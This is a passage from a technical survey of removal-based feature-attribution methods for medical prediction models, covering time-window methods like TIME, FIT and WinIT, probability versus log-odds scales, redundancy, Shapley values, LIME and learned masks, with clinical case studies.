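The search correctly keeps steps 1 and 2, but only narrowly. With γ = 0.9, the limit would be 0.162 and the search would discard step 1, because swapping that step alone does little harm while its correlated neighbour stays in place. Sood and Craven used γ = 0.9 to analyse intensive-care data, where consecutive readings are often very similar, so some of the windows they report may be too short.

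TIME also tests whether each effect could be due to chance. It repeats the swap many times and computes

p = (1 + number of swaps in which the error did not rise) / (1 + number of swaps).

When a model ignores many variables, some of them will often pass such a test by luck. With 76 useless variables and the usual limit of p < 0.05, about four would appear important. TIME therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth is at most k × q/m, and accepts the first k findings. The procedure is designed to keep the expected share of false findings among those accepted below q, which Sood and Craven set at 10%. They test a variable's window only if the variable passes, and the order only if the window passes.

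In simulations with 10 variables and 20 time steps, Sood and Craven knew which five variables each model used. TIME found 93% of them, and 3.7% of its findings were false. Ordinary permutation of single time steps found 84%, and replacing values with zero found 68%. The simulated models suited TIME because each relevant variable had exactly one continuous window.

Sood and Craven then examined an LSTM that predicts death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using MIMIC-III, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. TIME found 31 of the 76 variables important. Almost all of their windows covered the later part of the 48 hours, and for some variables the order of the values mattered, which suggests that the network had learned to detect trends. When they retrained the network on only those variables and windows, its AUROC was 0.835, against 0.838 for the original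 and an average of 0.801 for networks trained on randomly chosen variables and windows. Because random selections scored almost as well, this test does little to distinguish good selections from mediocre ones. Permuting single time steps did just as well as TIME, at 0.837, but selected 225 separate windows instead of 31.

The unit of removal also affects what a statistical test can detect. When Sood and Craven applied the false-discovery correction to single time steps in the intensive-care data, none passed. This may be partly because, with 200 swaps, p can't fall below 1/201, or about 0.005. Four of the 76 variables must reach that minimum before any can pass, compared with 182 of the 76 × 48 = 3,648 single time steps.

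TIME assumes that every patient's series has the same length and regular, aligned time steps. Hospital monitors can produce such data, but lifetime diagnosis records don't have this structure. If a model relies on two separate periods, TIME reports one long window covering both.

### What a removal leaves in the model's memory

Sood and Craven studied models that make one prediction at the end of the sequence. When a model predicts at every step, hiding a stretch of data can affect its output long after the hidden stretch ends. In a recurrent network, a change at one step passes into every later hidden state. In a simple case, hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, changing one input by 1 still changes the hidden state by 0.35 ten steps later and by 0.10 after 22 steps. The gates in a real network can preserve a change for much longer or erase it immediately, so the duration has to be measured.

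In *Occlusion-Based Explanations in Deep Recurrent Models for Biomedical Signals*, Resta, Monreale and Bacciu (2021) measured the effect of occlusion in networks that estimate a continuous blood-pressure curve from an electrocardiogram and a fingertip optical pulse signal. Each signal has 1,250 values over ten seconds. They set one window of an input to zero and compared the new output curve with the original. They then cut both curves into short segments and counted the segments in which the average difference exceeded a threshold.

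Hiding 25 steps (0.2 seconds) of the electrocardiogram disturbed the output of a gated recurrent unit network, a simpler relative of the LSTM, for 188 steps on average. The disturbance lasted 138 steps in a recurrent network with added convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring time steps. The average was zero for a convolutional autoencoder, which has no recurrent memory, because the effect never exceeded the threshold.

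Recurrent memory does not explain all of the results. Hiding 75 steps disturbed the first network for only 91 steps, fewer than hiding 25 did. In another task, estimating chest vibrations from an electrocardiogram and breathing, the autoencoder was disturbed the longest. A 125-step gap in the electrocardiogram affected it for 155 steps, compared with 88 for the plain recurrent network. An autoencoder compresses the recording and builds its output from the compressed version, so the effect of a gap can also spread through the compression.

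For a model that predicts at every step, then, a removal score needs two times, the time a of the removed data and the time b of the prediction:

score(a, b) = prediction at b from the full record − prediction at b without the item at a.

If the model reads only the past, the score is zero whenever b comes before a. That leaves 48 × 49/2 = 1,176 scores for a single variable over 48 hours. Methods for such models differ mainly in which of these scores they use.

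### FIT: crediting the newest observations

Tonekaboni and colleagues introduced FIT (feature importance in time) in *What went wrong and when?* (2020) to measure each observation's effect when it arrives. FIT estimates how much of the shift in the model's prediction from one time step to the next a single new observation can account for.

It measures shifts by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a yes-or-no outcome with probabilities p and q,

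KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when p and q are equal and positive otherwise. Write pₜ for the prediction from everything up to time t, and pₜ(x) for the prediction when x is the only new observation the model knows, with simulated values for the others. Then

FIT score of x = KL(pₜ‖pₜ₋₁) − KL(pₜ‖pₜ(x)).

The first term is the whole shift since the last time step. The second is the part left unexplained when only x is known. Suppose three new results arrive within an hour, and a patient's predicted risk rises from 0.10 to 0.30 in that time. The whole shift is KL(0.30‖0.10) = 0.154.

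| Only new result known | Predicted risk | Unexplained shift | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.147 |
| Blood pressure | 0.12 | 0.115 | 0.039 |
| Potassium | 0.08 | 0.205 | −0.052 |

Creatinine alone accounts for almost all of the shift. Potassium has a negative score because, on its own, it would have moved the prediction in the opposite direction. A positive score means that an observation moved the prediction towards its new value, which may be a higher or lower risk than before.

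The formula can't credit an observation for a delayed effect. If the prediction doesn't move when an observation arrives, the first term is zero and the score can't be positive. If the observation changes the prediction two hours later, FIT divides the credit among the results that arrive at that time. It can even give each of them full credit, because the earlier observation is already in the record. The model then reaches the new prediction whichever new result it is given, so the second term is close to zero for each.

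### WinIT: crediting delayed effects

*Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) presents WinIT ("windowed feature importance in time"), a method designed for delayed effects. Removing one earlier observation is not enough, because later readings of the same variable often carry the same information. If a patient's blood pressure drops at hour 3 and stays low, deleting the hour-3 reading leaves the low readings at hours 4 and 5 in place.

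WinIT therefore removes whole stretches and subtracts. Let i(a, b) be the absolute change in the prediction at time b when the analyst removes a variable from time a through time b. The credit for the observation at a is

I(a, b) = i(a, b) − i(a + 1, b),

and for the newest observation, where a = b, it is simply i(b, b). A second model simulates the removed values from the record before the stretch begins. Suppose the blood-pressure readings have these effects on the prediction at hour 5.

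| Hours removed | Change in prediction | Credit for the first hour removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When the hour-3 reading remains, it shows that the pressure has dropped, so the simulator fills in low values for hours 4 and 5 and the prediction hardly changes. When that reading is removed too, the simulator fills in normal values and the prediction changes a great deal. The method therefore attributes the change to hour 3.

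The credits add up to 0.18, the effect of removing the whole stretch, because the intermediate terms cancel. (For a two-outcome model, the published formula adds the changes in both probabilities, which doubles all these numbers.) WinIT then averages each observation's credits over the predictions in a window, usually ten time steps long, that starts with the observation. As with FIT, the result does not show whether an observation raised or lowered the risk. The simulator also ignores the other variables' values during the removed stretch, so the values it generates may be inconsistent with them.

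Leung and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with three variables and 80 time steps. The correct output changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one variable, or two steps after it in the delayed version. Only one of the 240 observations causes the change, so a perfect method ranks it first. They also used a model that predicts death from 28 variables recorded over 48 hours in MIMIC-III, with an AUROC of 0.81. For each patient, they hid the 50 observations that each method ranked highest and measured the fall in AUROC.

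| Method | Average rank, immediate spike | Average rank, delayed spike | Fall in AUROC, MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with random values | 5.2 | 15.6 | 0.067 |
| FIT | 1.0 | 167.6 | 0.073 |
| Dynamask (a learned mask) | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.082 |
| WinIT | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.099 |

FIT's drop from first place to 168th is consistent with the weakness in its formula. WinIT needed a window of at least three time steps to capture the two-step delay, and longer windows added little. Dynamask's ranks somewhat overstate its performance, because it gives many observations the same score and Leung and colleagues counted each tie at its best possible rank.

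The intensive-care result depends partly on how the test hides data. When Leung and colleagues hid an observation, they also replaced every later reading of that variable with the last value before the hidden one. This hides more data for methods that favour early observations. They repeated the test but stopped hiding a variable once it had changed by more than one standard deviation. WinIT's fall in AUROC shrank to 0.076 but was still the largest, and the order of some other methods changed. WinIT's running time rises in proportion to the length of its window, which the analyst still has to choose.

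### Intensive care at five-minute resolution

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) applies 14 explanation methods to a much larger problem. Its model, a small transformer, predicts every five minutes whether a patient's circulation will fail within the next 12 hours. A seven-day record has 231 variables at 2,016 time steps, or 465,696 pairs of variable and time. Removing them one at a time would take about 78 minutes per patient at ten milliseconds per run. It would also produce 465,696 scores for each of the 2,016 predictions, or about 939 million in all, though nearly half must be zero if the model doesn't use future data.

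For two patients with repeated periods of circulatory failure, Yadav and Subbian compared the maps for two consecutive predictions, made five minutes apart during a period of failure. With occlusion, ablation, permutation and most gradient-based methods, the maps differed markedly, although a patient's condition should change little in that time. They regard this inconsistency as a failure of the methods, but the model itself may rely on different readings at each step even when its predictions are similar. They judged the maps by eye and did not report how much the two predictions differed, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

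Ablating single readings produced maps that looked like random noise. The heart-rate example at the start of this section suggests that this happens because, when readings are five minutes apart, the neighbours of a deleted reading carry nearly the same information. The true effect of the deletion is then tiny, and small irregularities in the model can dominate the score. Longer windows would reduce the problem, but Yadav and Subbian had no clinical basis for choosing a length, and short windows made occlusion extremely slow.

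They also found that occlusion, ablation and permutation maps for a given time often assigned importance to later observations. This is puzzling because they had built the model to use only current and past data, so changing a later reading should not affect its output. An occlusion window that spans the prediction time could explain this, since every step in the window gets the same score, including later ones. But that can't explain the result for readings removed one at a time, which suggests that the software or the model is the cause.

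FIT produces a single map for the whole stay, but its scores jumped abruptly from one time step to the next. Yadav and Subbian suggest that it overemphasizes brief changes in the prediction. This is likely because FIT gives positive scores only when the prediction changes. They recommend learned masks, whose scores varied more smoothly and rose before failure began. However, one of the two masks they tested is optimized for smoothness, so its smooth scores are weak evidence that it is more accurate. They did not test WinIT or TIME.

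Yadav and Subbian also saw no clear way to combine thousands of maps into one. Langbein, Koenen and colleagues (2026), in *A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs*, address this problem for models whose output is a whole curve, such as the predicted course of a patient's blood lactate over 24 hours. If φ(s) is a feature's effect on the output at time s, the combined effect at time t is

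Φ(t) = sum over s of K(t, s) × φ(s),

where K(t, s) is a weight that the analyst chooses. If K is 1 when s = t and 0 otherwise, each output time gets its own separate explanation, as in most earlier methods. A K that is large for related times lets an effect at hour 10 count towards the explanation of the hours around it. Adding up Φ(t) over all t gives one score for the whole curve.

The weights can determine which feature ranks first. Suppose one drug raises predicted lactate by 0.10 at hour 10 only, and another raises it by 0.08 at hour 18 only. With equal weights the first drug ranks higher, but if hour 18 counts double, the second scores 0.16 and ranks first. Langbein and colleagues prove that no choice of non-negative weights can reverse the order of two features if one has at least as large an effect as the other at every time. This holds for effects on the prediction but not, in general,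 for effects on the model's error. Their intensive-care example is a toy model, and their tests on real data use financial markets and energy demand.

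## Measuring the change in probability, log-odds or accuracy

A removal score also depends on the scale used to measure the change. Suppose that deleting an entry lowers one patient's predicted risk from 0.946 to 0.866 and another's from 0.10 to 0.039. The first fall is slightly larger in probability, but the second is about ten times as large in the logarithm of the probability. The two are about equal in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p).

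### Three scales for one prediction

Write p for the risk on the full record and q for the risk after the removal. The usual scores for a single prediction are

drop in probability = p − q

drop in log-probability = ln p − ln q

drop in log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)).

Here is what a fall of exactly one unit of log-odds looks like at three starting risks.

| Risk before | Risk after | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability | Drop in log-odds |
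|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.946 | 0.866 | 0.080 | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.269 | 0.231 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.93 | 1 |

The drop in log-probability measures relative change, so the same drop in probability gives a smaller value when the risk starts higher. It also depends on which outcome the analyst explains. If a removal lowers the risk of death from 0.90 to 0.80, the log-probability of death falls by 0.12. The same removal raises the chance of survival from 0.10 to 0.20, and the log-probability of survival rises by 0.69. The log-odds change by 0.81 for both outcomes, with opposite signs.

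For a single patient, the choice of scale doesn't change the order of features removed one at a time. The starting risk p is fixed, and all three scores grow as q, the risk after removal, falls, so the features always rank from lowest q to highest. The order can change when the analyst compares patients or averages over them. If deleting code A lowers one patient's risk from 0.50 to 0.40, and deleting code B lowers another's from 0.020 to 0.005, A has the larger effect in probability (0.10 against 0.015), but B has the larger effect in log-odds (1.40 against 0.41).

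Methods that average over borrowed or simulated values must also choose whether to average probabilities or log-odds, because the log-odds of an average probability need not equal the average log-odds. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which, once a feature is unknown, the model's log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2. The corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.982, average 0.741, which is only 1.05 in log-odds. If the full record gives 4, the feature's score is 2 when log-odds are averaged and 2.95 when probabilities are averaged. When two methods disagree about a feature, the analyst should therefore first check that they explain the same quantity, as *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires of all the methods it compares.

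### Evidence and saturation

The main argument for log-odds is that evidence adds up on this scale. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) starts from a form of Bayes' rule:

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before it + weight of evidence,

where the weight is the logarithm of how much more common the evidence is among people who have the outcome than among those who don't. A finding twice as common among patients who later die adds ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the starting risk. It raises a risk of 0.10 to 0.18 and a risk of 0.90 to 0.95. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) applies the idea to single words in a sentence and credits the log-odds score to Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's work of 2008. It uses logarithms to base 2, so a word scores 1 if removing it halves the odds. Such a score still describes the model's response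 with every other word in place, which may differ from the true weight of the evidence.

Most risk models compute something like log-odds internally and convert it to a probability in the last step. The conversion curve is nearly flat close to 0 and 1, so a large change in the internal value may barely move the probability, an effect called saturation. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives the example of a fall in log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, which lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Starting from a probability of 0.50, the same fall would lower it to 0.15.

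Delaunay tested seven language models that read a text and return a probability for each permitted answer. One invented emergency note describes a man with sudden facial droop and slurred speech, and one model gives a probability of 0.987 that he needs immediate care. Deleting any single word changes this probability by less than 0.01. The change is 0.008 for "minutes", 0.007 for "droop" and 0.005 for "glasses", which comes from a remark about his reading glasses.

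Delaunay blames both saturation and redundancy for this poor ranking. Saturation can explain why the scores are small, but not their order, which stays the same when they are converted to log-odds (roughly 0.49, 0.44 and 0.33). Redundancy is the more likely reason for the order, since a note without "droop" still mentions slurred speech.

The scale did affect the order when Delaunay used SHAP instead of deleting one word at a time. In probability, "ambulance" ranked second and "droop" fifth, while in log-odds the top three were "droop", "slurred" and "sudden". This advantage of log-odds was not consistent on ordinary text, and log-odds did worse at detecting rules that require two code words together.

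Log-odds exaggerates differences near zero. A fall from 0.0001 to 0.000001 counts as 4.6 units, although both risks are negligible. Programs therefore keep probabilities away from 0 and 1. Delaunay treated every probability below 0.0001 as 0.0001, and every probability above 0.9999 as 0.9999. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017) replaces each probability p with (pN + 1)/(N + K), where N is the number of training cases and K the number of classes. With 1,000 cases and two classes, this turns a zero into about 0.001. Rounding causes similar trouble for people who can see only a model's displayed output. If a purchased model displays a risk of 99%, the unrounded value could be anywhere from 98.5% to 99.5%, a range of more than one unit of log-odds.

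### Stanford's palliative-care model

A Stanford University model shows how much these choices can matter in practice. *Improving palliative care with deep learning* (Avati, Jung and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to estimate a patient's chance of dying in the next 3 to 12 months. Each night the system evaluated every admitted patient and sent those with a positive prediction to the attention of the hospital's palliative-care team, which supports seriously ill people. The data covered 221,284 patients, about 7% of whom died in that 3-to-12-month period.

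The network's input was the previous 12 months of diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and hospital encounters. Avati and colleagues divided the year into four consecutive slices of 30, 60, 90 and 185 days, starting with the most recent, and used the count of each code in each slice as a separate feature. They added age, sex, race and ethnicity, and summary statistics such as the number of different codes. After they dropped features found in 100 or fewer patients, 13,654 remained, and the average patient had nonzero values for 74 of them. The network was feedforward, with 18 hidden layers, and its input captured the order of events only through the four slices. Its AUROC was 0.93.

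To explain a prediction, one study deleted all occurrences of one code from the patient's record, rebuilt the features from what was left, and ran the network on the result. It defined the code's influence as the fall in the network's output. Because the features were rebuilt, one deletion could change four counts and several summary statistics at once. A code's influence therefore includes its contribution to how much activity the record shows.

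They considered only codes that the patient had, and gave three reasons:

- A medical record is a log that only grows, so every feature is zero or positive and deletion has a natural meaning.
- The team wanted to know why a risk was high. The reasons for a low risk are an endless list of illnesses that the patient does not have.
- Adding a brain-cancer code to a record would raise the predicted risk a great deal, but that says nothing useful about a patient without brain cancer.

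The restriction also limits the calculation to a few dozen runs for a typical patient. Every record includes age and sex, so Avati and colleagues handled these differently, setting the age to zero and swapping the sex.

### Two patients with high predicted risks

They published explanations for two randomly chosen patients, one who died within the year and one who did not.

| | First patient | Second patient |
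|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.946 | 0.909 |
| Outcome | Died | Survived |
| Largest influence | 0.0051 (history of bladder cancer) | 0.2239 (number of scans) |
| Second largest | 0.0019 (history of prostate cancer) | 0.1299 (cancer spread to the liver) |
| Influence of scans | 0.0012 (21 scans) | 0.2239 (19 scans) |

The network gave both patients a high risk, but the largest influence is 44 times as large for the second as for the first. The unit of these numbers is uncertain because the 2018 article defines influence as a drop in log-probability, while *Improving Palliative Care with Deep Learning* (Avati, Jung and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, reports the same numbers as drops in probability. The largest influences can be converted to log-odds under either definition.

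| If influence is a drop in | First patient, log-odds | Second patient, log-odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.090 | 1.32 | 15 |
| Probability | 0.096 | 1.52 | 16 |

The first patient's risk lies on a flatter part of the curve, so saturation at the output accounts for a factor of about three, but a fifteenfold difference remains unexplained. The two patients had almost the same number of scans, yet deleting the scans had at least 60 times as much effect on the second patient's log-odds. The effect of scans must therefore depend on the rest of the record or on the slices in which they fell, which the published table does not give.

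Redundancy could explain much of what remains. The first patient was 81, with two past cancers, failing lungs, scans of the spine and 60 days in hospital. Deleting the history of bladder cancer leaves plenty of other evidence of serious illness. The 15 influences listed for this patient add up to only 0.019, and subtracting all of them would still leave a risk of about 0.93. No single entry on the list was necessary for the high prediction, although the entries may well have produced it together. For the second patient, the network apparently had fewer substitutes for the scans and the cancer codes.

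Testing for redundancy would require deleting groups of related entries together, which Avati and colleagues did not report doing. If removing both cancers and their related procedures sharply lowered the first patient's log-odds, redundancy would be the explanation; otherwise, the predicted risk would depend on something else. The lists also omit every factor whose removal raised the risk and stop at five factors per category, so readers cannot see opposing effects. One patient of each kind is too few to conclude that the network's false alarms tend to depend on scans.

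The score for age is hard to interpret for a different reason. Changing the first patient's age from 81 to zero lowered the output by only 0.0010. The network may have hardly used age for this patient, but the altered record also describes a newborn with a history of prostate cancer, and the output for such a record may mean very little.

The palliative-care team reviewed the charts of 50 patients with high predicted risks and judged every patient suitable for referral. This review supports the model's predictions but does not test the influence scores.

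### Does the feature help the model to be right?

The influence scores ignore what happened to the patients. Covert and colleagues distinguish them from scores based on the model's loss, which measure whether a feature makes a prediction more or less correct. A common loss for one patient is −ln(probability given to the actual outcome), and the score is

loss without the feature − loss with the feature.

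The accuracy score is the increase in loss when an input is deleted. For a patient who died, it equals the drop in the log-probability of death. For a survivor, the two can have opposite signs. If the influences for the second Stanford patient, who survived, are drops in log-probability, deleting the scans lowers the predicted risk from 0.909 to 0.727. The loss then falls from 2.40 to 1.30, so the scans have an accuracy score of −1.10 because they made the prediction worse by raising the predicted risk.

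Analysts usually compute accuracy scores over a whole test set, and the measure they choose determines which changes they can detect. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If deleting a feature lowered every patient's log-odds by one unit, the AUROC would stay the same, even though many patients' predicted risks had fallen by more than half. Plain accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, changes only when a patient's predicted risk crosses the decision threshold.

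### Two studies of COVID-19 patients

Mehrdad, Shamout and colleagues (2023), in *Deep learning for deterioration prediction of COVID-19 patients*, used accuracy scores to compare vital signs. They trained an LSTM and a convolutional network on records of 37,006 patients with COVID-19 in New York to predict whether a patient would die, enter intensive care or need a breathing tube in the next 3 to 24 hours. The inputs were 24 hours of heart rate, temperature and oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen), plus background data such as age and diabetes. The convolutional network performed better, with an AUROC of 0.934 for the next 3 hours and 0.884 for the next 24.

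Mehrdad and colleagues then set one feature at a time to zero across the test set and measured how much accuracy, AUROC and AUPRC fell. AUPRC summarizes the share of a model's alarms that are correct as it detects more of the true cases. Among the vital signs, heart rate mattered most in both networks, followed by oxygen saturation and temperature. Age mattered most among the background features.

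The replacement value was always zero, but its effect depended on how the feature was coded. The researchers had standardized the vital signs, so a zero gave every patient an average heart rate. They had coded age as a group from 1 to 18, so a zero put every patient in an age group that does not exist. For a yes-or-no feature such as hypertension, a zero changed only the records of patients who had the condition. The high score for age could therefore come partly from the unfamiliar input, and the scores are not strictly comparable.

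When Mehrdad and colleagues trained the convolutional network on patients without COVID-19, oxygen saturation moved ahead of heart rate. They suggest that heart rate may be a distinctive marker of deterioration in COVID-19. The comparison is weak support for this because about 16% of the patients with COVID-19 deteriorated, compared with 5% of the others, and the second network had a much lower AUPRC. Correlation between the vital signs, which the researchers warn about, could also have let each network rely on a different one for much the same information.

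The choice of accuracy measure can change the list of important features even within one trained model. Moorman, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2026), in *Use of machine learning models to predict mechanical ventilation, ECMO, and mortality*, trained an LSTM on the first three days of hospital data from 10,378 patients with COVID-19 to predict how long each patient would need a ventilator, whether they would need ECMO (a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body), and whether they would die. The researchers shuffled each feature among the held-out patients 100 times and measured the results in three ways, including the F-score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases found.

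| Measure | Features that mattered most to the LSTM |
|---|---|
| F-score | Oxygen saturation |
| AUROC | Oxygen saturation, blood pressure, age, body mass index, weight |
| AUPRC | Heart rate and race also important |

Reporting only the F-score would have suggested that the network depended on little besides oxygen saturation. Moorman and colleagues also note that shuffling a feature can improve predictions for one outcome while worsening them for another, so a score that combines the outcomes could hide both effects.

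When an outcome is rare, measuring importance by the drop in F-score can also make an informative feature appear useless. Only 15 of the 10,378 patients received ECMO, which implies about three in the held-out fifth of the data. The LSTM identified none of them, yet its average F-score for ECMO, weighted by the number of patients in each class, was 0.997. Shuffling a feature cannot lower the F-score for the ECMO patients, which is already zero, and the weighted average almost entirely reflects the patients who did not receive ECMO.

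### Signed and absolute scores

The meaning of a removal score's sign depends on the quantity measured. If the score measures a change in the prediction, the sign gives the direction of the feature's effect and the absolute value gives its strength, as *TIMING* (2025) notes for time series. If it measures a change in accuracy, a positive sign means that the feature made the model more accurate. For example, the occlusion results for heart rate show that it made the COVID-19 networks more accurate, but not whether a fast heart rate raised or lowered a patient's predicted risk.

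Many displays order features by the absolute value of their influence. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes this as the convention for plots of Shapley values. This order suits an analyst who wants to find everything the model relies on, including entries that lower the risk. The Stanford lists instead ordered entries by signed influence and omitted the negative ones, which suits a doctor who wants to know only why a risk is high. A prescription that cut a patient's predicted risk by 0.20 might come first in a list ordered by absolute value, but the Stanford method would leave it out.

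Positive and negative scores can also cancel when they are averaged over patients. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* keeps the signs when it averages each feature's scores over 2,000 examples, but also reports the share of examples with the majority sign. This share distinguishes a feature that raises nearly everyone's risk slightly from one that raises it for 60% of patients and lowers it for the rest, even if both average 0.02.

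## Redundant and interacting features

Removing one feature at a time can give a score of zero to a feature that a model relies on heavily. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from three event codes:

log-odds = −3 + 2 × max(A, B) + 3 × C,

where each letter is 1 if the record contains the code and 0 if it does not. A could be a diabetes diagnosis and B an insulin prescription. Either one tells this model that the patient has diabetes, and the other then adds nothing. For a patient with all three codes, deletion has these effects.

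| Codes deleted | Log-odds | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.88 |
| A | 2 | 0.88 |
| B | 2 | 0.88 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | −1 | 0.27 |
| A, B and C | −3 | 0.05 |

Deleting A, B and C one at a time gives scores of 0, 0 and 3 in log-odds. These add up to 3, but deleting all three codes together lowers the log-odds by 5. An analyst who saw only the individual scores would conclude that A and B don't affect the prediction, when together they raise this patient's predicted risk from 0.50 to 0.88.

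Features that work only in combination cause the opposite error. If the formula contained 2 × min(A, B) instead, only patients with both codes would get the extra risk, and deleting either code would lower the log-odds by 2. The three scores would then add up to 7, because the same two units count for both A and B.

### What Shapley values add and hide

A code's Shapley value is its average effect on the log-odds over all the orders in which an analyst could add the codes to an empty record. In three of the six possible orders, A enters before B and raises the log-odds by 2. In the other three, B is already present and A adds nothing, so A's Shapley value is 1. B's value is also 1, and C's is 3 because C adds 3 in every order. The values add up to 5, the difference in log-odds between this record and an empty one, and both redundant codes now receive credit.

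The averaging also hides how A and B work together. Three different rules give exactly the same Shapley values for this patient.

| Rule for A and B | Drop in log-odds without A | Drop without A and B | Shapley value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: 2 × max(A, B) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| They add up: A + B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both are needed: 2 × min(A, B) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Without code A, the model would predict a risk of 0.88 for the patient if either code is enough, 0.73 if the codes' effects add up, and 0.50 if both codes are required. A doctor who suspects that a clerk entered code A by mistake therefore needs the deletion score, because the Shapley value is the same in all three cases.

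Some interactions exist only on one scale. C always adds 3 to the log-odds, but it adds 0.45 to the probability for an empty record and 0.61 for a record that already contains A or B. On the probability scale, the Shapley values are 0.14 for A, 0.14 for B and 0.56 for C, and C's value depends partly on its interaction with the other two codes.

### Removing groups

An analyst can detect redundancy by deleting two codes together and subtracting the sum of their separate scores from the score for the pair. The difference is 2 − 0 − 0 = 2 under the "either" rule, 0 if the codes' effects are additive, and 2 − 2 − 2 = −2 if the prediction requires both. A positive difference indicates redundancy, and a negative one indicates codes that depend on each other.

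Deciding which codes to delete together is harder. A history of 400 items has 79,800 pairs and about 10.6 million groups of three. Testing every pair may still not be enough, because if any one of three prescriptions is sufficient to raise the predicted risk, deleting two of them changes nothing. Medical classifications offer ready-made groups, such as all diagnoses of heart disease, but they put a diagnosis, a drug and a blood test in different groups even when all three indicate the same illness to the model.

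### Sampling many joint removals: LIME and KernelSHAP

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, and KernelSHAP, which comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), avoid choosing the groups in advance. Both follow much the same procedure:

1. Draw many random combinations of items to remove.
2. Run the model on each altered record.
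3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output from which items remain. Each altered record supplies one row of ones and zeros, with a one for every item kept.
4. Use the coefficient of each item as its score.

They differ mainly in how much weight each altered record gets in the fit. LIME favours records close to the original, with weights that fall exponentially as the distance grows. KernelSHAP gives a record that keeps s of its d items the weight

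(d − 1) / (C(d, s) × s × (d − s)),

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from d. With ten items, a record that keeps or loses only one has 70 times the weight of a record that keeps five. The formula is infinite for the full record and the empty one, so the fit has to match the model exactly on both. This is why the scores add up to the full change in the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a proof that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the fit includes every possible combination.

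In the example, KernelSHAP returns 1, 1 and 3. The fitted linear formula is wrong even when only A is removed from the record. It gives log-odds of −3 + 1 + 3 = 1, or a risk of 0.73, while the model still returns 0.88.

LIME's scores for A and B depend on the width of its neighbourhood. If all records have equal weight, A and B score 1 each. If a record's weight halves with each code removed, they score 0.67. If it falls to a tenth with each code removed, they score 0.18, close to the zero that single deletions give, because the fit then depends mostly on records with one code missing. C scores 3 in every case. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) likewise found that replacing LIME's weights with KernelSHAP's substantially changes how features share non-linear effects.

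Exact Shapley values for 400 items would require 2⁴⁰⁰ altered records, so the software takes a sample. *Interpreting a Recurrent Neural Network's Predictions of ICU Mortality Risk* (Ho, Aczon and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual sample size as twice the number of inputs plus 2,048. That makes 2,848 altered records for 400 items, compared with 401 runs for removing one item at a time. If the analyst takes the missing values from 100 other patients, the total rises to 284,800 runs, or about 47 minutes at ten milliseconds each. *An unexpected unity* reports that the regression estimates Shapley values much more accurately than averaging over a sample of orders, for a decision tree that used ten features and for one that used three of 100. Sampling still adds uncertainty to the scores, a problem that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines for LIME.

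### Learned masks

LIME and KernelSHAP average over many joint removals, whereas a learned mask searches for one especially informative removal. The idea comes from work on images. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, adapted it to time series in a method called Dynamask:

1. Give every measurement a weight m between 0 and 1.
2. Blend each value with a replacement: new value = m × real value + (1 − m) × replacement.
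3. Run the model on the blended record and measure how far the prediction has moved.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the objective below, and repeat from step 2.

objective = prediction error + λₐ × area penalty + λ꜀ × jump penalty

Minimising the prediction error alone would tend to keep every measurement, so the area penalty limits how much the mask keeps. The analyst chooses a fraction a of the measurements, and the penalty is the squared distance between the sorted weights and a mask in which that fraction of the weights are 1 and the rest are 0. The penalty therefore also pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. For ten measurements and a = 0.2, a mask with two ones and eight zeros has a penalty of 0, while a mask with all ten weights at 0.2 has the same sum but a penalty of 8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² = 1.6.

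The jump penalty adds up the size of each change in weight from one time step to the next. Marking three consecutive hours in the middle of a record gives a penalty of 2, for one rise and one fall, while marking three separate hours gives a penalty of 6. The penalty therefore favors the smoothness that Yadav and Subbian valued in their critical-care comparison. Crabbé and van der Schaar fit masks with different values of a and choose the smallest one that keeps the prediction error below a set limit, which gives the shortest explanation.

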